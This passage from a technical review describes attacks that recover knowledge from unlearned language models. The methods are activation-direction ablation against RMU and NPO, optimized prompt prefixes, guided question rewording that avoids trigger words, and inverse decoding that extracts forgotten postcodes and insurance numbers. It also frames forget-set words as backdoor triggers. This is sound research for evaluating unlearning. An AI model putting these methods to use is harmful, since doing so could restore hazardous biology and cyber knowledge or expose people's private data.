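The basic attack needs the original model, which Zephyr's developers published. A developer who unlearns hazardous knowledge before release would presumably keep the original private. Łucki and colleagues therefore also estimated the directions from the RMU model alone, by comparing its activations on forget-set questions with its activations on harmless text, either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions. The table compares these results with those of the other versions of the attack.

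| Version of the attack on RMU | WMDP biology | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Own direction at each layer, original model available | 64.7 | 1.01 |
| Layer 7 only, original model available | 56.7 | 0.78 |
| One direction for all layers | 54.2 | 0.70 |
| No original model, contrast with MMLU questions | 54.6 | 0.72 |
| No original model, contrast with Wikipedia | 52.5 | 0.66 |

Without the original model, the attack still restores about two-thirds of the lost points, but it does more damage, lowering MMLU from 57.1% to 53.7% with MMLU questions as the contrast and to 52.4% with Wikipedia. This is probably because biology questions differ from encyclopedia articles in ordinary ways as well as in the noise. The difference in means mixes the two, so the projection also deletes some legitimate information about biology. MMLU questions may make the better contrast because they share the format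 of the forget-set questions. They also worked better in cybersecurity, where the scores were 39.3% with MMLU questions and 37.3% with Wikipedia. An attacker who lacks the original model can also make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model.

In another variant, Łucki and colleagues replaced the difference in means with the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled activations of both models vary most. Its success depended on how the question was formatted. Chat models like Zephyr normally receive a question inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking, but an evaluator can also supply the bare text. Removing this component gave 53.7% with the template but only 34.1% without it, barely more than no attack. Removing the difference in means worked in both formats and reached 63.0% with the template, out of a possible 63.5%.

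An evaluator who had tried only the principal component, and only on bare text, would have concluded that RMU resists ablation.

### NPO has no planted direction

NPO should be harder to attack this way. Its objective doesn't specify a vector, so training can change each layer differently. Łucki and colleagues applied the per-layer attack to their NPO model and raised its biology score from 29.5% to only 45.1%, a recovery fraction of 0.45. MMLU fell from 52.1% to 45.6%. Removing a direction at a single layer raised the biology score to at most about 38%, at layer 15, so NPO's unlearning, unlike RMU's, doesn't seem to depend on a small group of layers. In cybersecurity, the full attack reduced MMLU to 25.6%, about chance level.

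They took NPO's resistance to this and other attacks as a sign of deeper unlearning. But MMLU also fell, and removing directions that carry information about other subjects harms those subjects too, so some of the missing biology score may be damage from the attack rather than knowledge that NPO erased. Their attack without the original model is another reason for caution. With the Wikipedia contrast, it reached 49.4% on NPO, more than the version that compared against the original model, so the standard attack was not the strongest available.

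Other NPO models were much less resistant. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran the per-layer attack on two versions of NPO whose retain terms keep the output probabilities close to those of the original model. The original model scored 64.5% in biology. Ablation raised one version from 28.8% to 62.4% and the other from 27.0% to 61.0%, recovery fractions of 0.94 and 0.91. Łucki and colleagues had instead used ordinary training on the retain set, and this or some other training detail may explain the difference. These WMDP scores don't show whether the attack harmed general ability, as it did in the earlier experiment.

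The same work suggests why ablation might succeed against NPO, which doesn't plant a vector. It argues, using an approximation that holds for small disturbances, that adding noise to the activations on forget-set text usually raises the model's loss on that text. NPO raises this loss directly, so the two kinds of method may end up making similar changes. As evidence, the work reports that layer 8 reacted much less to extra random noise on forget-set text in both RMU and NPO models than in the original model, as if its input were already noisy. This makes the similarity plausible, but it doesn't show that NPO's changes line up along a single direction.

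### Six unlearned versions of Llama

A researcher later took the single-direction attack beyond Zephyr, to six publicly available unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% in biology.

| Method | Unlearned | After ablation | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 0.57 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 0.64 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 0.19 |

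ILU-RMU adds a term meant to keep later fine-tuning from undoing the unlearning, but the term gave no protection against ablation. IDK-AP belongs to the refusal-target family and has no noise to remove, which fits its low figure. The researcher found no confirmed recovery for the other two models, one trained with gradient difference and one with NPO plus the ILU term. The scores are the best that the attack reached. For the four methods that act on output probabilities, they were selected from 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, so they are probably biased somewhat upward. Random directions produced no significant recovery, so deleting an arbitrary part of the activations does not help. MMLU scores stayed flat.

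The fractions for the two RMU models are a little below the 0.71 from Zephyr. They aren't new evidence for the deep part, because they come from the weaker attack, which uses one direction.

One comparison in this experiment shows how much knowing the unlearning method helps. The researcher also extracted the refusal direction, which generic attacks on chat models remove. In ILU-RMU, ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, so the direction was the right one for refusals. The biology score did not rise, and the confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points. In the same model, the same operation on the noise direction closed 61% of the gap.

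The researcher also read what the ablated models wrote. Among the sampled questions whose answer changed under the attack, the text supported the correct option in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the model contradicted itself, wrote something incoherent, or chose the right letter without supporting it. The attack did not cause all of these failures, since even where the RMU model had been right all along, 37% of its explanations were contradictory, against about 7% for the original Llama. The NPO model wrote incoherent text on every subject, so its 0.64 is hard to interpret as recovered knowledge. The samples were small, but they suggest that a recovery fraction based on answer letters overstates what a user could get from the attacked model. The failures may also reflect some of the damage that the deep hypothesis predicted.

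### Ablation against newer relatives of RMU

Several variants change the vector that RMU adds, including Adaptive RMU and Random Steering Vector (RSV). RSV's target is the original activation plus a random vector, so its objective explicitly keeps the original content. Dang, Hoang and colleagues attacked RMU, Adaptive RMU and RSV using a direction for each layer. They also attacked versions trained with their own technique, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which adds small random disturbances to activations on retain-set text during training. They designed RNA to stop a stray forget-set word from ruining the answer to a harmless question, not to prevent recovery.

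| Method | Unlearned | After ablation | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 64.0 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 64.8 | 1.01 |
| RSV | 27.8 | 61.9 | 0.93 |
| RMU with RNA | 30.5 | 59.4 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive RMU with RNA | 31.3 | 58.8 | 0.83 |
| RSV with RNA | 31.3 | 59.8 | 0.86 |

The first row replicates the result on RMU almost exactly. RMU also recovers at least as fully as RSV. RMU's objective is to replace the activation and RSV's is only to add to it, yet both models behave as if training had added a vector. RNA lowers recovery somewhat, but most of the knowledge remains recoverable.

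Directions estimated on one subject also work on the other. Removing directions found with cybersecurity text restored the RMU model's biology score to 61.2%. The same transfer reached only 50.4% for RSV. This is probably because RMU's vectors have only positive entries, so any two point in similar directions, while RSV's entries can have either sign, so two of its vectors would be nearly perpendicular. If so, an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which subject the developer removed from an RMU model.

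A developer could also push the activations in a meaningful direction instead of a random one. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues built such models by adding a vector that represents truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. On forgotten subjects, these models tend to write more coherent text than RMU models, which produce gibberish, but they are no harder to attack, because any fixed vector leaves a direction that an attacker can remove. Ablation returned the biology score to between 62.5% and 63.8%, against 63.9% originally, and MMLU ended up higher than before the attack. The attack would probably also work on ReVa, a separate variant that replaces RMU's random vector with a refusal vector and so closely resembles one of these models.

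The attack had mixed results against the opposite design, which trains the model to suppress a concept's component in the activations instead of adding one. It restored between 47% and 79% of the lost points for the three concept vectors, although these models had forgotten less to begin with. The method is meant to delete a direction, but it multiplies the component it subtracts by a number far larger than 1. This leaves a large component pointing the other way, which ablation can remove.

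*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tests another variant of RMU, which adds latent adversarial training so that the model learns to withstand deliberate disturbances of its activations. The benchmark measures robustness to relearning, fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and rounding of the weights, but not to ablation of a noise direction. Standard RMU resists ablation poorly, so good results on those four tests would be weak evidence that this variant resists it.

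*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) tests an attack similar to ablation on its own method, LUNAR, which shifts forget-set activations toward the region where the model refuses. The attacker, who is assumed to know the planned shift and the layer, subtracts the shift from the activations there. This attack was ineffective. The paper suggests that training never reaches its target exactly, so subtracting the planned shift does not restore the original activations. That explanation is a reason to try the stronger attack, which uses a difference in means to capture the average shift that training actually produced. On RMU, the best results came from measuring this difference at several layers.

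*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) argues that most unlearning changes the dominant components of the activations, the few directions along which the activations vary most, and that these components are easy to rebuild. The paper introduces RMU-MCU, which changes the many minor components instead. It reports that fine-tuning the unlearned model to match the original model's activations on the forget set could not reliably reconstruct the minor components. If the change is spread across that many directions, ablating one direction per layer should also recover little. But the fine-tuning result is only indirect evidence of this, because fine-tuning toward the old activations and projecting out a measured direction can fail for different reasons.

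## Keeping the input from triggering RMU's noise

Ablation removes RMU's noise after the model has added it, so the attacker must be able to change the activations. An attacker who can only write the prompt has to write one that doesn't trigger the noise. Łucki and colleagues found two ways to do this, by putting optimized text in front of the question and by altering the question itself.

### RMU as a detector

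Łucki and colleagues began by chatting with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. It was fully capable on harmless subjects, but some everyday questions made its answers incoherent. When they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model started with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled a word, then wrote nonsensical phrases, and ended in repeated fragments. Words such as "viruses" and "pathogens" had the same effect, regardless of the question's purpose.

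They compare RMU to a step function, which is zero up to some point and then jumps to a fixed value. The activations stay almost unchanged until a trigger word appears, and every later token carries the noise, as in the biology question whose activations changed at the 23rd token. They also plotted activations from hazardous questions and from Wikipedia text along the two directions of greatest variation, and a straight line almost separated the two groups.

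Łucki and colleagues hypothesize that the answer about bacteria breaks down slowly because of a feedback loop, in which a mildly suspicious word in the question leads the model to write more words on the same subject, and each of these adds noise.

Because the noise persists, an attacker gains little by disabling only some of the trigger words. If a question contains five trigger words and a change to the text disables each one independently with a probability of 70%, the question stays free of noise only about 17% of the time.

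### Why GCG failed against RMU

GCG adds a string $s$ after the question $x$ to make an agreeable opening of the reply, $y^*$, more probable. It minimizes

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x, s)$$

At each step, GCG computes how the loss would change with a different token at each position of the string, and uses this gradient to shortlist replacements. It tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Li and colleagues ran GCG on an RMU model in a small qualitative test and could not extract answers.

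Dang and colleagues explain this result by assuming, as they did for RMU's gibberish, that every token of a forget-set question has the activation $c\,\mathbf{u}$ plus a small error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$. To check the effect on confidence, they let the original and unlearned models write 30 tokens in reply to each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest logit at each step. The RMU model's highest logits were lower and more tightly clustered.

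The same assumption makes GCG's gradient nearly useless. Let $e_i$ stand for the choice of token at position $i$, $J$ for the attacker's loss, and $g$ for the layers above the noise. Then

$$\nabla_{e_i} J\big(g(h_\theta(x))\big)\approx\nabla_{e_i} J\big(g(c\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon})\big)\approx 0$$

The target $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the same for every prompt, so only the error depends on the prompt, and it shrinks as unlearning becomes more accurate. GCG then cannot reliably choose its shortlist.

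An early draft of this work gave a different argument. There, Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, considered an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs and tries random changes of variance $\nu$. They estimated the probability that the attacker picks a wrong direction as

$$P\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu\,(G_{\text{unl}}^2+G_{\text{orig}}^2)}{2}}\right)$$

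where $G_{\text{unl}}$ and $G_{\text{orig}}$ are the lengths of the loss gradient in the two models, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. The draft says that the attacker goes wrong "with high probability", but this expression can never exceed one half. It also grows with the gradients, whereas the final version attributes RMU's robustness to a gradient close to zero. The draft concedes that real attacks are not random.

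The argument in the final version is better, but it explains only why one search fails. A step function has zero slope on both sides of the step, so a flat gradient can't show whether the step is near or far. The image defences that hid the gradient had the same weakness. The assumption is also too strong, because tokens before the first trigger word carry no noise, and the success of ablation shows that the error still contains most of the information about the question.

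GCG's objective has a more basic fault, because getting the model to begin its response agreeably doesn't remove RMU's noise. Łucki and colleagues confirmed this by giving the RMU model a question and the start of a correct answer, then letting it continue. The model still produced gibberish, however much of the answer they supplied.

### The adapted search

Łucki and colleagues based their search, which they call enhanced GCG, on a successor to GCG by Thompson and Sklar. Enhanced GCG differs from the standard attack in three ways that matter here.

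Its objective compares activations. For a piece of text $p$ placed in front of the question, its central term is, in simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\sum_{t} w_t\left\|h_\theta(t\mid p)-h_{\text{ref}}(t\mid p)\right\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(t\mid p)$ and $h_{\text{ref}}(t\mid p)$ are the activations of token $t$ in the unlearned and original models when both read the same text, and $w_t$ is a weight. The term is small when the unlearned model processes the question as the original would. For RMU, they measured it at the three layers that unlearning had changed. The search still uses some target text, but takes it from the original model's own reply.

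The optimized text also comes before the question. In a language model, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a string placed after the question, as in GCG, can't affect the activations of the question's words, which have already triggered the noise. Text placed before the question can change how the model processes the trigger words.

The third change applies only to RMU. It gives early tokens more weight and starts the comparison within the question instead of at the reply. Noise at one token corrupts everything after it, so the search has to correct the first noisy token before correcting later ones can help.

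They optimized the text on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, then put it in front of every question. Six questions are less than half a percent of the biology test, so the text could hardly have supplied the answers. For comparison, they trained the third model in the table with DPO to prefer refusals over correct answers on the hazardous subjects. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% in biology and 42.6% in cybersecurity.

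| Model | Biology, before | Biology, after | Recovery fraction | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 53.9 | 0.70 | 27.7 | 35.3 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 46.0 | 0.47 | 32.7 | 37.0 | 0.43 |
| Refusal-trained (DPO) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 0.58 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 0.35 |

In both subjects, the attack restored a larger share of the lost points in the RMU model than in the model that had only learned to refuse. This is some evidence against the claim that unlearning protects better than refusal training, though the attack had extra adjustments for RMU. Ablation recovered nearly all of the points that the attack failed to restore in the RMU model, so those points are not evidence of erasure. In the NPO model, the attack restored 0.47 of the lost points, close to the 0.45 that ablation restored.

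The results also depend on whether the prompt uses the chat template. Łucki and colleagues found several optimized strings that worked only with the template or only without it. In the most extreme case, the score was 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it.

### Right answers and poor text

The attack sometimes restored correct answer choices without restoring readable prose, and sometimes did the reverse. Łucki and colleagues collected 24 optimized strings of varying strength, placed each before WMDP questions and had the RMU model generate 50 tokens. They then measured the generated text's perplexity, which is how improbable the text was under the original model. Fluent writing usually has low perplexity.

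More accurate strings tended to produce more fluent text up to an accuracy of about 40%, but above that the link disappeared. With the chat template, the most accurate strings did not produce the most fluent text, and the strings that did varied widely in accuracy. Łucki and colleagues report that it was fairly easy to get the RMU model to answer in coherent sentences, but that the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

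The scoring method partly explains this. Scoring a multiple-choice question only requires comparing four probabilities once, right after the question, while a written answer requires generating many tokens in a row. If RMU's noise does reinforce itself, any technical term in the answer could trigger it again.

Many jailbreak studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains certain phrases or if another language model judges it helpful. On an RMU model, these tests would count confident nonsense as a success and miss knowledge the model still has when its output is illegible.

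### Unguided and guided changes to the question

The second attack alters the question itself and leaves out the extra text. RMU edits only early layers, which deal mostly with the surface form of words, so Łucki and colleagues suspected that unusual spellings might not trigger its noise. They first made changes at regular intervals in the question, regardless of what the words meant, trying 13 kinds of change at six spacings. The model seemed somewhat more likely to discuss hazardous subjects, but its WMDP score barely changed. Paraphrases, translations into less common languages and worked examples in the prompt did not help much either.

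They then reused the noise direction they had computed for ablation. The closer a token's activation at layer 7 lies to this direction, the more noise it carries, so they could find where the noise began in each question and change the text only there. On the altered questions, the RMU model came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model.

Both models answered the same altered questions in that comparison, so the gap of 2.2 points means that RMU's unlearning had almost stopped affecting the choice of answer. It doesn't mean that the RMU model returned to 64.4%, because altered text can be harder for any model to read.

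Altering the questions did not fully remove RMU's effect on prose. Łucki and colleagues took replies that the original model had written to the unaltered questions and measured their perplexity, or how improbable they were, under the RMU model. With the unaltered question as the prompt, perplexity was about 1,600 times as high as under the original model. With the altered question, it was about 16 times as high. This is a large improvement, but the RMU model remains much further from the original than the multiple-choice gap suggests.

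The unguided and guided attacks changed the text in similar ways but in different places. Changes at regular intervals leave some trigger words intact, and one is enough to spoil the rest of the question. The changes to harmless words only make the question harder to read. An evaluator who stopped after trying 13 kinds of unguided change would have seen many attacks fail and had apparently good reason to call RMU robust to misspelling.

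An attacker needs access to activations to find where to alter a question, but anyone who can prompt a model can use the altered version. The questions that Łucki and colleagues had altered for Zephyr also raised the biology accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, by up to 29%. The NPO and refusal-trained models also revealed more when given these questions. An attacker could therefore prepare questions on an open model and send them to a closed one. This weakens the argument that RMU only has to protect models with private weights, although the test was favourable to transfer because the developers of RMU had released both the Zephyr and Mixtral versions.

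### Forget-set words as backdoor triggers

The answer about bacteria shows that RMU's triggers also affect people who aren't attacking the model. Dang and colleagues study this problem in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, where they describe unlearning as a backdoor attack that the developer carries out by accident. In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone adds examples to the training data that teach a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. In RMU, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words are the triggers, and $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the behaviour they set off. On this account, unlearning both hides the knowledge and makes the model fragile.

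To measure the fragility, they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of a well-known virus that appears often in the forget set. The original model did slightly better on these modified questions, presumably because an absurd option is easy to rule out, but the unlearned models did worse. In the table, "MSE" and "KL" are two ways of keeping the model's outputs on retain-set text close to the original's, and RNA is the defence that Dang and colleagues propose.

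| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the stray word | With the stray word, after RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO with KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO with MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO with MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

So trigger words also affect methods other than RMU. Performance dropped more on average for methods that act on output probabilities, and for one of them it fell to chance. The size of the effect also depends on the word. Dang and colleagues compared two-word phrases from the forget set and found that those closest in meaning to their source document did the most damage. This suggests that the detector responds to degrees of relevance, and that the step function is a simplification. For RMU, a larger $c$ made stray words more harmful, but it also lowers the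 WMDP score faster, which gives developers a reason to choose it.

### Random Noise Augmentation

Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) changes the retain term of the training objective. It adds a small random vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the original model's activations at one layer, with a new draw each time:

$$\left\|h_\theta(t)-\big(h_{\text{ref}}(t)+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\right\|^2$$

For methods that act on output probabilities, RNA passes the noise through the rest of the original model and uses the slightly disturbed output as the target. The noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances on harmless text, including those that a stray word causes. RNA needs no extra passes through the network. How it works is less clear for RMU, because the random vector averages to zero and so, over many draws, changes the squared distance only by a constant. Any benefit must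 come from the randomness it adds to individual training steps.

Dang and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. They estimate the probability that RNA cancels the harm from a stray word as

$$P\approx\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance from the stray word, $\nu$ is the variance of the noise that RNA adds, and $r$ compares the model's sensitivity with and without the word. If $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, the probability is about 35%. It can't exceed 50% for any values, so the case for RNA rests on the experiments.

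Those experiments mostly test harmless use. Dang and colleagues assume that a customer sees only inputs and outputs and includes a forget-set word by chance. In this setting, RNA helped every method in the table and left ordinary MMLU and WMDP scores nearly unchanged. It also raised scores on college biology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the forget sets. With longer phrases of up to 16 words, it still helped several output-based methods a lot, but it helped RMU and its relatives very little.

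Unlike this customer, an attacker is asking about the forgotten subject and has to avoid setting off the noise. Dang and colleagues say that RNA does not erase knowledge, and they found no consistent effect on attacks that try to recover it. They tested ablation, pruning and the adapted search of Łucki and colleagues. When they optimized the search on cybersecurity material, it raised Adaptive RMU's biology score to 41.3% without RNA but only 34.2% with it. For DPO with MSE, the score after the search was higher with RNA (49.4%) than without it (32.5%). Models with RNA also relearned the forgotten subjects faster.

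The same experiments show that a prompt search can be unreliable, even when built for RMU. Against standard RMU without RNA, the search raised the cybersecurity score only from 28.6% to 30.4%, a recovery fraction of 0.11, compared with the 0.51 that Łucki and colleagues had reached. The reason is unclear, but Dang and colleagues describe their search as making a target continuation more probable, so it may have relied less on matching activations. Ablating directions taken from the same cybersecurity material raised the same model's score to 39.8%, a recovery fraction of 0.71.

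## Reading answers that gradient ascent pushed to the lowest probabilities

Gradient ascent leaves traces in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, rather than in the activations as RMU does. A model that never saw a person's postcode should not consistently rank the correct one high or low. After gradient ascent, a model may rank it last so consistently that an auditor can find it by looking for the least likely answer.

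### How raising the loss marks the answer

Suppose the next token must be one of ten digits and the right one is 7. Let $z_i$ be the logit of digit $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Gradient ascent lowers $\log p_7$. One step of size $\eta$, taken directly on the logits, gives

$$z_7 \leftarrow z_7-\eta\,(1-p_7),\qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j+\eta\,p_j \quad (j\neq 7)$$

This is a simplification, because real training changes the weights rather than the logits. In it, the push on the 7 grows as the digit becomes less likely, because $1-p_7$ approaches 1. The logits of the other nine digits rise a little at each step, and if they start out equal they stay equal.

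| Stage | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Partway through gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Later in gradient ascent | 0.0007 | 0.11 |

A model that had never seen the digit would also produce the second row, which doesn't reveal the correct digit. Gradient ascent continues past this point. By the third row, the 7 is about 150 times less likely than any other digit. Greedy decoding now outputs a wrong digit, so the unlearning passes an ordinary test, but the 7 is easy to identify because it has the lowest probability.

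The other candidates rarely have equal probabilities. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) assumes that training keeps their ratios fixed, so that as the target's probability falls from $p_t$ to zero, a runner-up's probability rises from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$. If "Paris" started at 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.02, "Lyon" would rise to 0.2. The update above changes the ratios slightly, because it raises likely alternatives by a larger factor than unlikely ones. An attacker also can't identify the answer by its rank until it falls below the least likely of the other candidates, which takes longer if some of them started out very improbable.

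Unlearned models often overshoot in this way, but not always. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports the average probability of the words that carry the answer in TOFU, the set of invented authors. When a small Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors, gradient ascent lowered this probability from 0.953 to 0.309, below the 0.384 of a retrained model. When it had to forget 10%, the probability fell only to 0.578, well above the retrained model's 0.415. Even 0.309 is far from the bottom of a ranking, so looking for the least likely answer would probably fail on most of these questions.

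*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books, tested for the same overshoot in whole texts. It measured how well a score based on the probability a model assigns to a text could separate the forgotten articles from articles the model had never seen. A separation score of 0.5 means no separation, and the retrained model scored 0.47. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored about 0.98, because the forgotten articles had become far less probable than unseen ones. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty instead scored close to 0, which means the forgotten articles still looked like training data. How far an answer's probability falls therefore depends on the retain term and on when the developer stops, as well as on the forget objective.

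### Inverse decoding

Hu and colleagues built an attack that exploits the overshoot. Their auditor knows the unlearning algorithm and sees everything in the forget set except the private values. For a question about an invented person's year of birth, the auditor gives the model the question and the answer up to the year, so the model only has to supply the missing value.

Call this text $q$, and let $v_{<t}$ be the tokens the auditor has already chosen. Restricted inverse greedy decoding picks the next token by

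$$v_t=\arg\min_{v\in\tilde{\mathcal V}_t}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,v_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal V}_t$ is the set of admissible tokens at that position. For an insurance number it is always the ten digits. For a Canadian postcode it alternates between letters and digits. The restriction is essential, because a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the least likely of them all is almost certainly junk. Gradient ascent only has to push the right digit below nine others for the attack to work.

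Because there are only eight blood types, the auditor instead computes the probability of each one as a complete string and picks the least probable. This rule is probably biased toward the AB types, since their strings are longer and multiplying more probabilities together tends to give a lower result.

### The invented private records

Hu and colleagues built a dataset in which every answer is short and has exactly one correct form. They combined 20 first names with 20 last names to make 400 people, and gave each a year of birth between 1975 and 2005, a blood type, a six-character postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Four differently worded questions about each detail make 6,400 question-answer pairs. One person's number gives no clue to another's, so a model can't work out a forgotten value from the records it keeps.

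They fine-tuned two open models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, on all the pairs until the models reproduced every answer word for word. They then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, refusal-target training and NPO. Each forget set covered one kind of detail, for 20 people if it was year of birth or blood type and for five if it was postcode or insurance number. The retain set was ten times as large and contained the same kind of detail for other people with the same first names.

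The training settings for each method were those with the best average of two scores, the error on the forgotten details and the accuracy on everything else. This affects the results because it rewards more error on the forgotten details, even beyond that of a model that never saw the data, and so favours the overshoot that inverse decoding exploits. A developer who aimed to match a retrained model would probably leave a weaker trace.

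### What inverse decoding recovered

The results use forget quality, which is the auditor's average error. A forget quality of 0 means the auditor got every value right, and higher numbers mean better apparent forgetting. For postcodes, the error is the share of the six characters that are wrong. For insurance numbers, it is the number of single-digit edits needed to reach the true number, divided by nine. For years, it is the distance from the true year divided by 20, capped at 1.

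After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the postcode error was 1.00 when the model answered directly and about 0.03 under inverse decoding. Hu and colleagues describe this as recovering nearly 97% of the forgotten postcodes, but the error is measured per character. With five people, four questions each and six characters per postcode, about 116 of 120 characters were right. In one published example, the true postcode is N5J2E7 and the unlearned models answer with long runs of digits. Inverse decoding returned the complete postcode from two of the models and G5J2E7 from the one trained with plain gradient ascent. The later characters were correct despite the wrong first letter, although training had lowered their probabilities only in text where the first letter was correct.

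The next table gives the error for the other two numerical details. "Most likely" is ordinary greedy decoding over the same admissible tokens.

| Method | Year, direct answer | Year, most likely | Year, least likely | Insurance number, direct answer | Insurance number, most likely | Insurance number, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
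| Gradient difference | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

For the three methods based on gradient ascent, recovering the answers depends almost entirely on whether the auditor searches the least likely outputs or the most likely ones. An auditor who restricted the output to digits and took the most likely ones would have found almost nothing. Rounding the weights, a generic attack, also recovered little by itself.

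The insurance numbers are stronger evidence of recovery than the birth years. A random nine-digit guess would get about 90% of the digits wrong, or slightly less by edit distance, so errors of 0.11 and 0.16 are far too low to be chance. For the birth years, someone who knew only that they fell between 1975 and 2005 could guess 1990 every time and average an error of about 0.39. Inverse decoding did slightly better than this on the gradient ascent model and slightly worse on the gradient difference model. Only the error of 0.07 for gradient ascent with a KL penalty clearly shows that the auditor recovered individual years.

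Hu and colleagues also tracked one gradient difference model during training. The error of its direct answers rose steadily, which a developer would read as progress. But the error under inverse decoding fell over the same period, so more unlearning made the details easier to recover, as the ten-digit example would suggest.

Inverse decoding recovered nothing from some models trained at the highest learning rates, but those models had also lost most or all of their accuracy on the details they were supposed to keep.

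### The retrained control

Some of the improvement might come from restricting the output to a valid format, since a valid guess usually scores better than gibberish even if the attack recovers nothing. To check, Hu and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on the dataset without the forget set and ran the same attack on it. Its error stayed the same for postcodes and insurance numbers, fell slightly for blood types and rose slightly for years. They attribute the small changes to chance, which is plausible with so few people in each forget set. Under attack, the three models based on gradient ascent always had a lower error than the retrained model, whether or not the retrained model was attacked.

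The attack could not have supplied the answers, because the auditor's list of admissible tokens contains nothing about any particular person. Any difference between one person's number and another's must come from the unlearned model.

The control doesn't show how the information got there, however. Gradient ascent trains on the true answers, so the model could have learned them during unlearning, by learning which answers to avoid. Applying gradient ascent to the retrained model, with the same forget set, might well teach it to avoid the right postcodes too. Inverse decoding would then recover postcodes that the model had never been taught to give. The attack's rising success during training fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that the old memory survives in an inverted form. Running the attack on the retrained model after gradient ascent would help to distinguish between the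 two.

The distinction makes no difference to a person whose insurance number is in the data, because the number can be extracted either way, but it matters for judging whether unlearning removes knowledge. Successful inverse decoding shows that the model contains the answer after unlearning, but it is weaker evidence that the original memory was never erased.

### Greedy decoding against refusals

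Refusal-target training leaves the true answer just below the refusal, so it calls for the opposite search. The auditor keeps the admissible tokens and takes the most likely one:

$$v_t=\arg\max_{v\in\tilde{\mathcal V}_t}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,v_{<t})$$

This is restricted greedy decoding. It gets around the refusal in two ways. The text already contains the start of a normal answer, so the model is past the point where it learned to refuse, and the admissible set excludes every word that a refusal would need. Hu and colleagues report these errors:

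| Detail | DeepSeek-7B, direct answer | DeepSeek-7B, restricted greedy | Qwen3-8B, direct answer | Qwen3-8B, restricted greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The original models made no errors, so these figures convert easily into recovery fractions, which for DeepSeek are 0.96 for years of birth but only 0.38 for insurance numbers. The second fraction is low partly because unlearning seems to have been incomplete before the attack. A model that always refused would have an error close to 0.9 on insurance numbers, because the scoring replaces a missing number with a random one. The error of 0.53 before any attack therefore suggests that the model was still giving correct or nearly correct numbers for many of the questions.

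In the published examples, inverse decoding on the refusal-trained model returned wrong values for all four details, while restricted greedy decoding returned the exact year and insurance number and five of the six characters of the postcode. An auditor who doesn't know the training objective could run both searches, but would have no obvious way to choose between the two answers. If the model often refuses, that would suggest using the answer from restricted greedy decoding.

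### Why NPO resists both searches

NPO's push against the true answer fades as the answer becomes unlikely. To see how fast, write $s$ for the log-ratio between the current and original probabilities of the answer:

$$s=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

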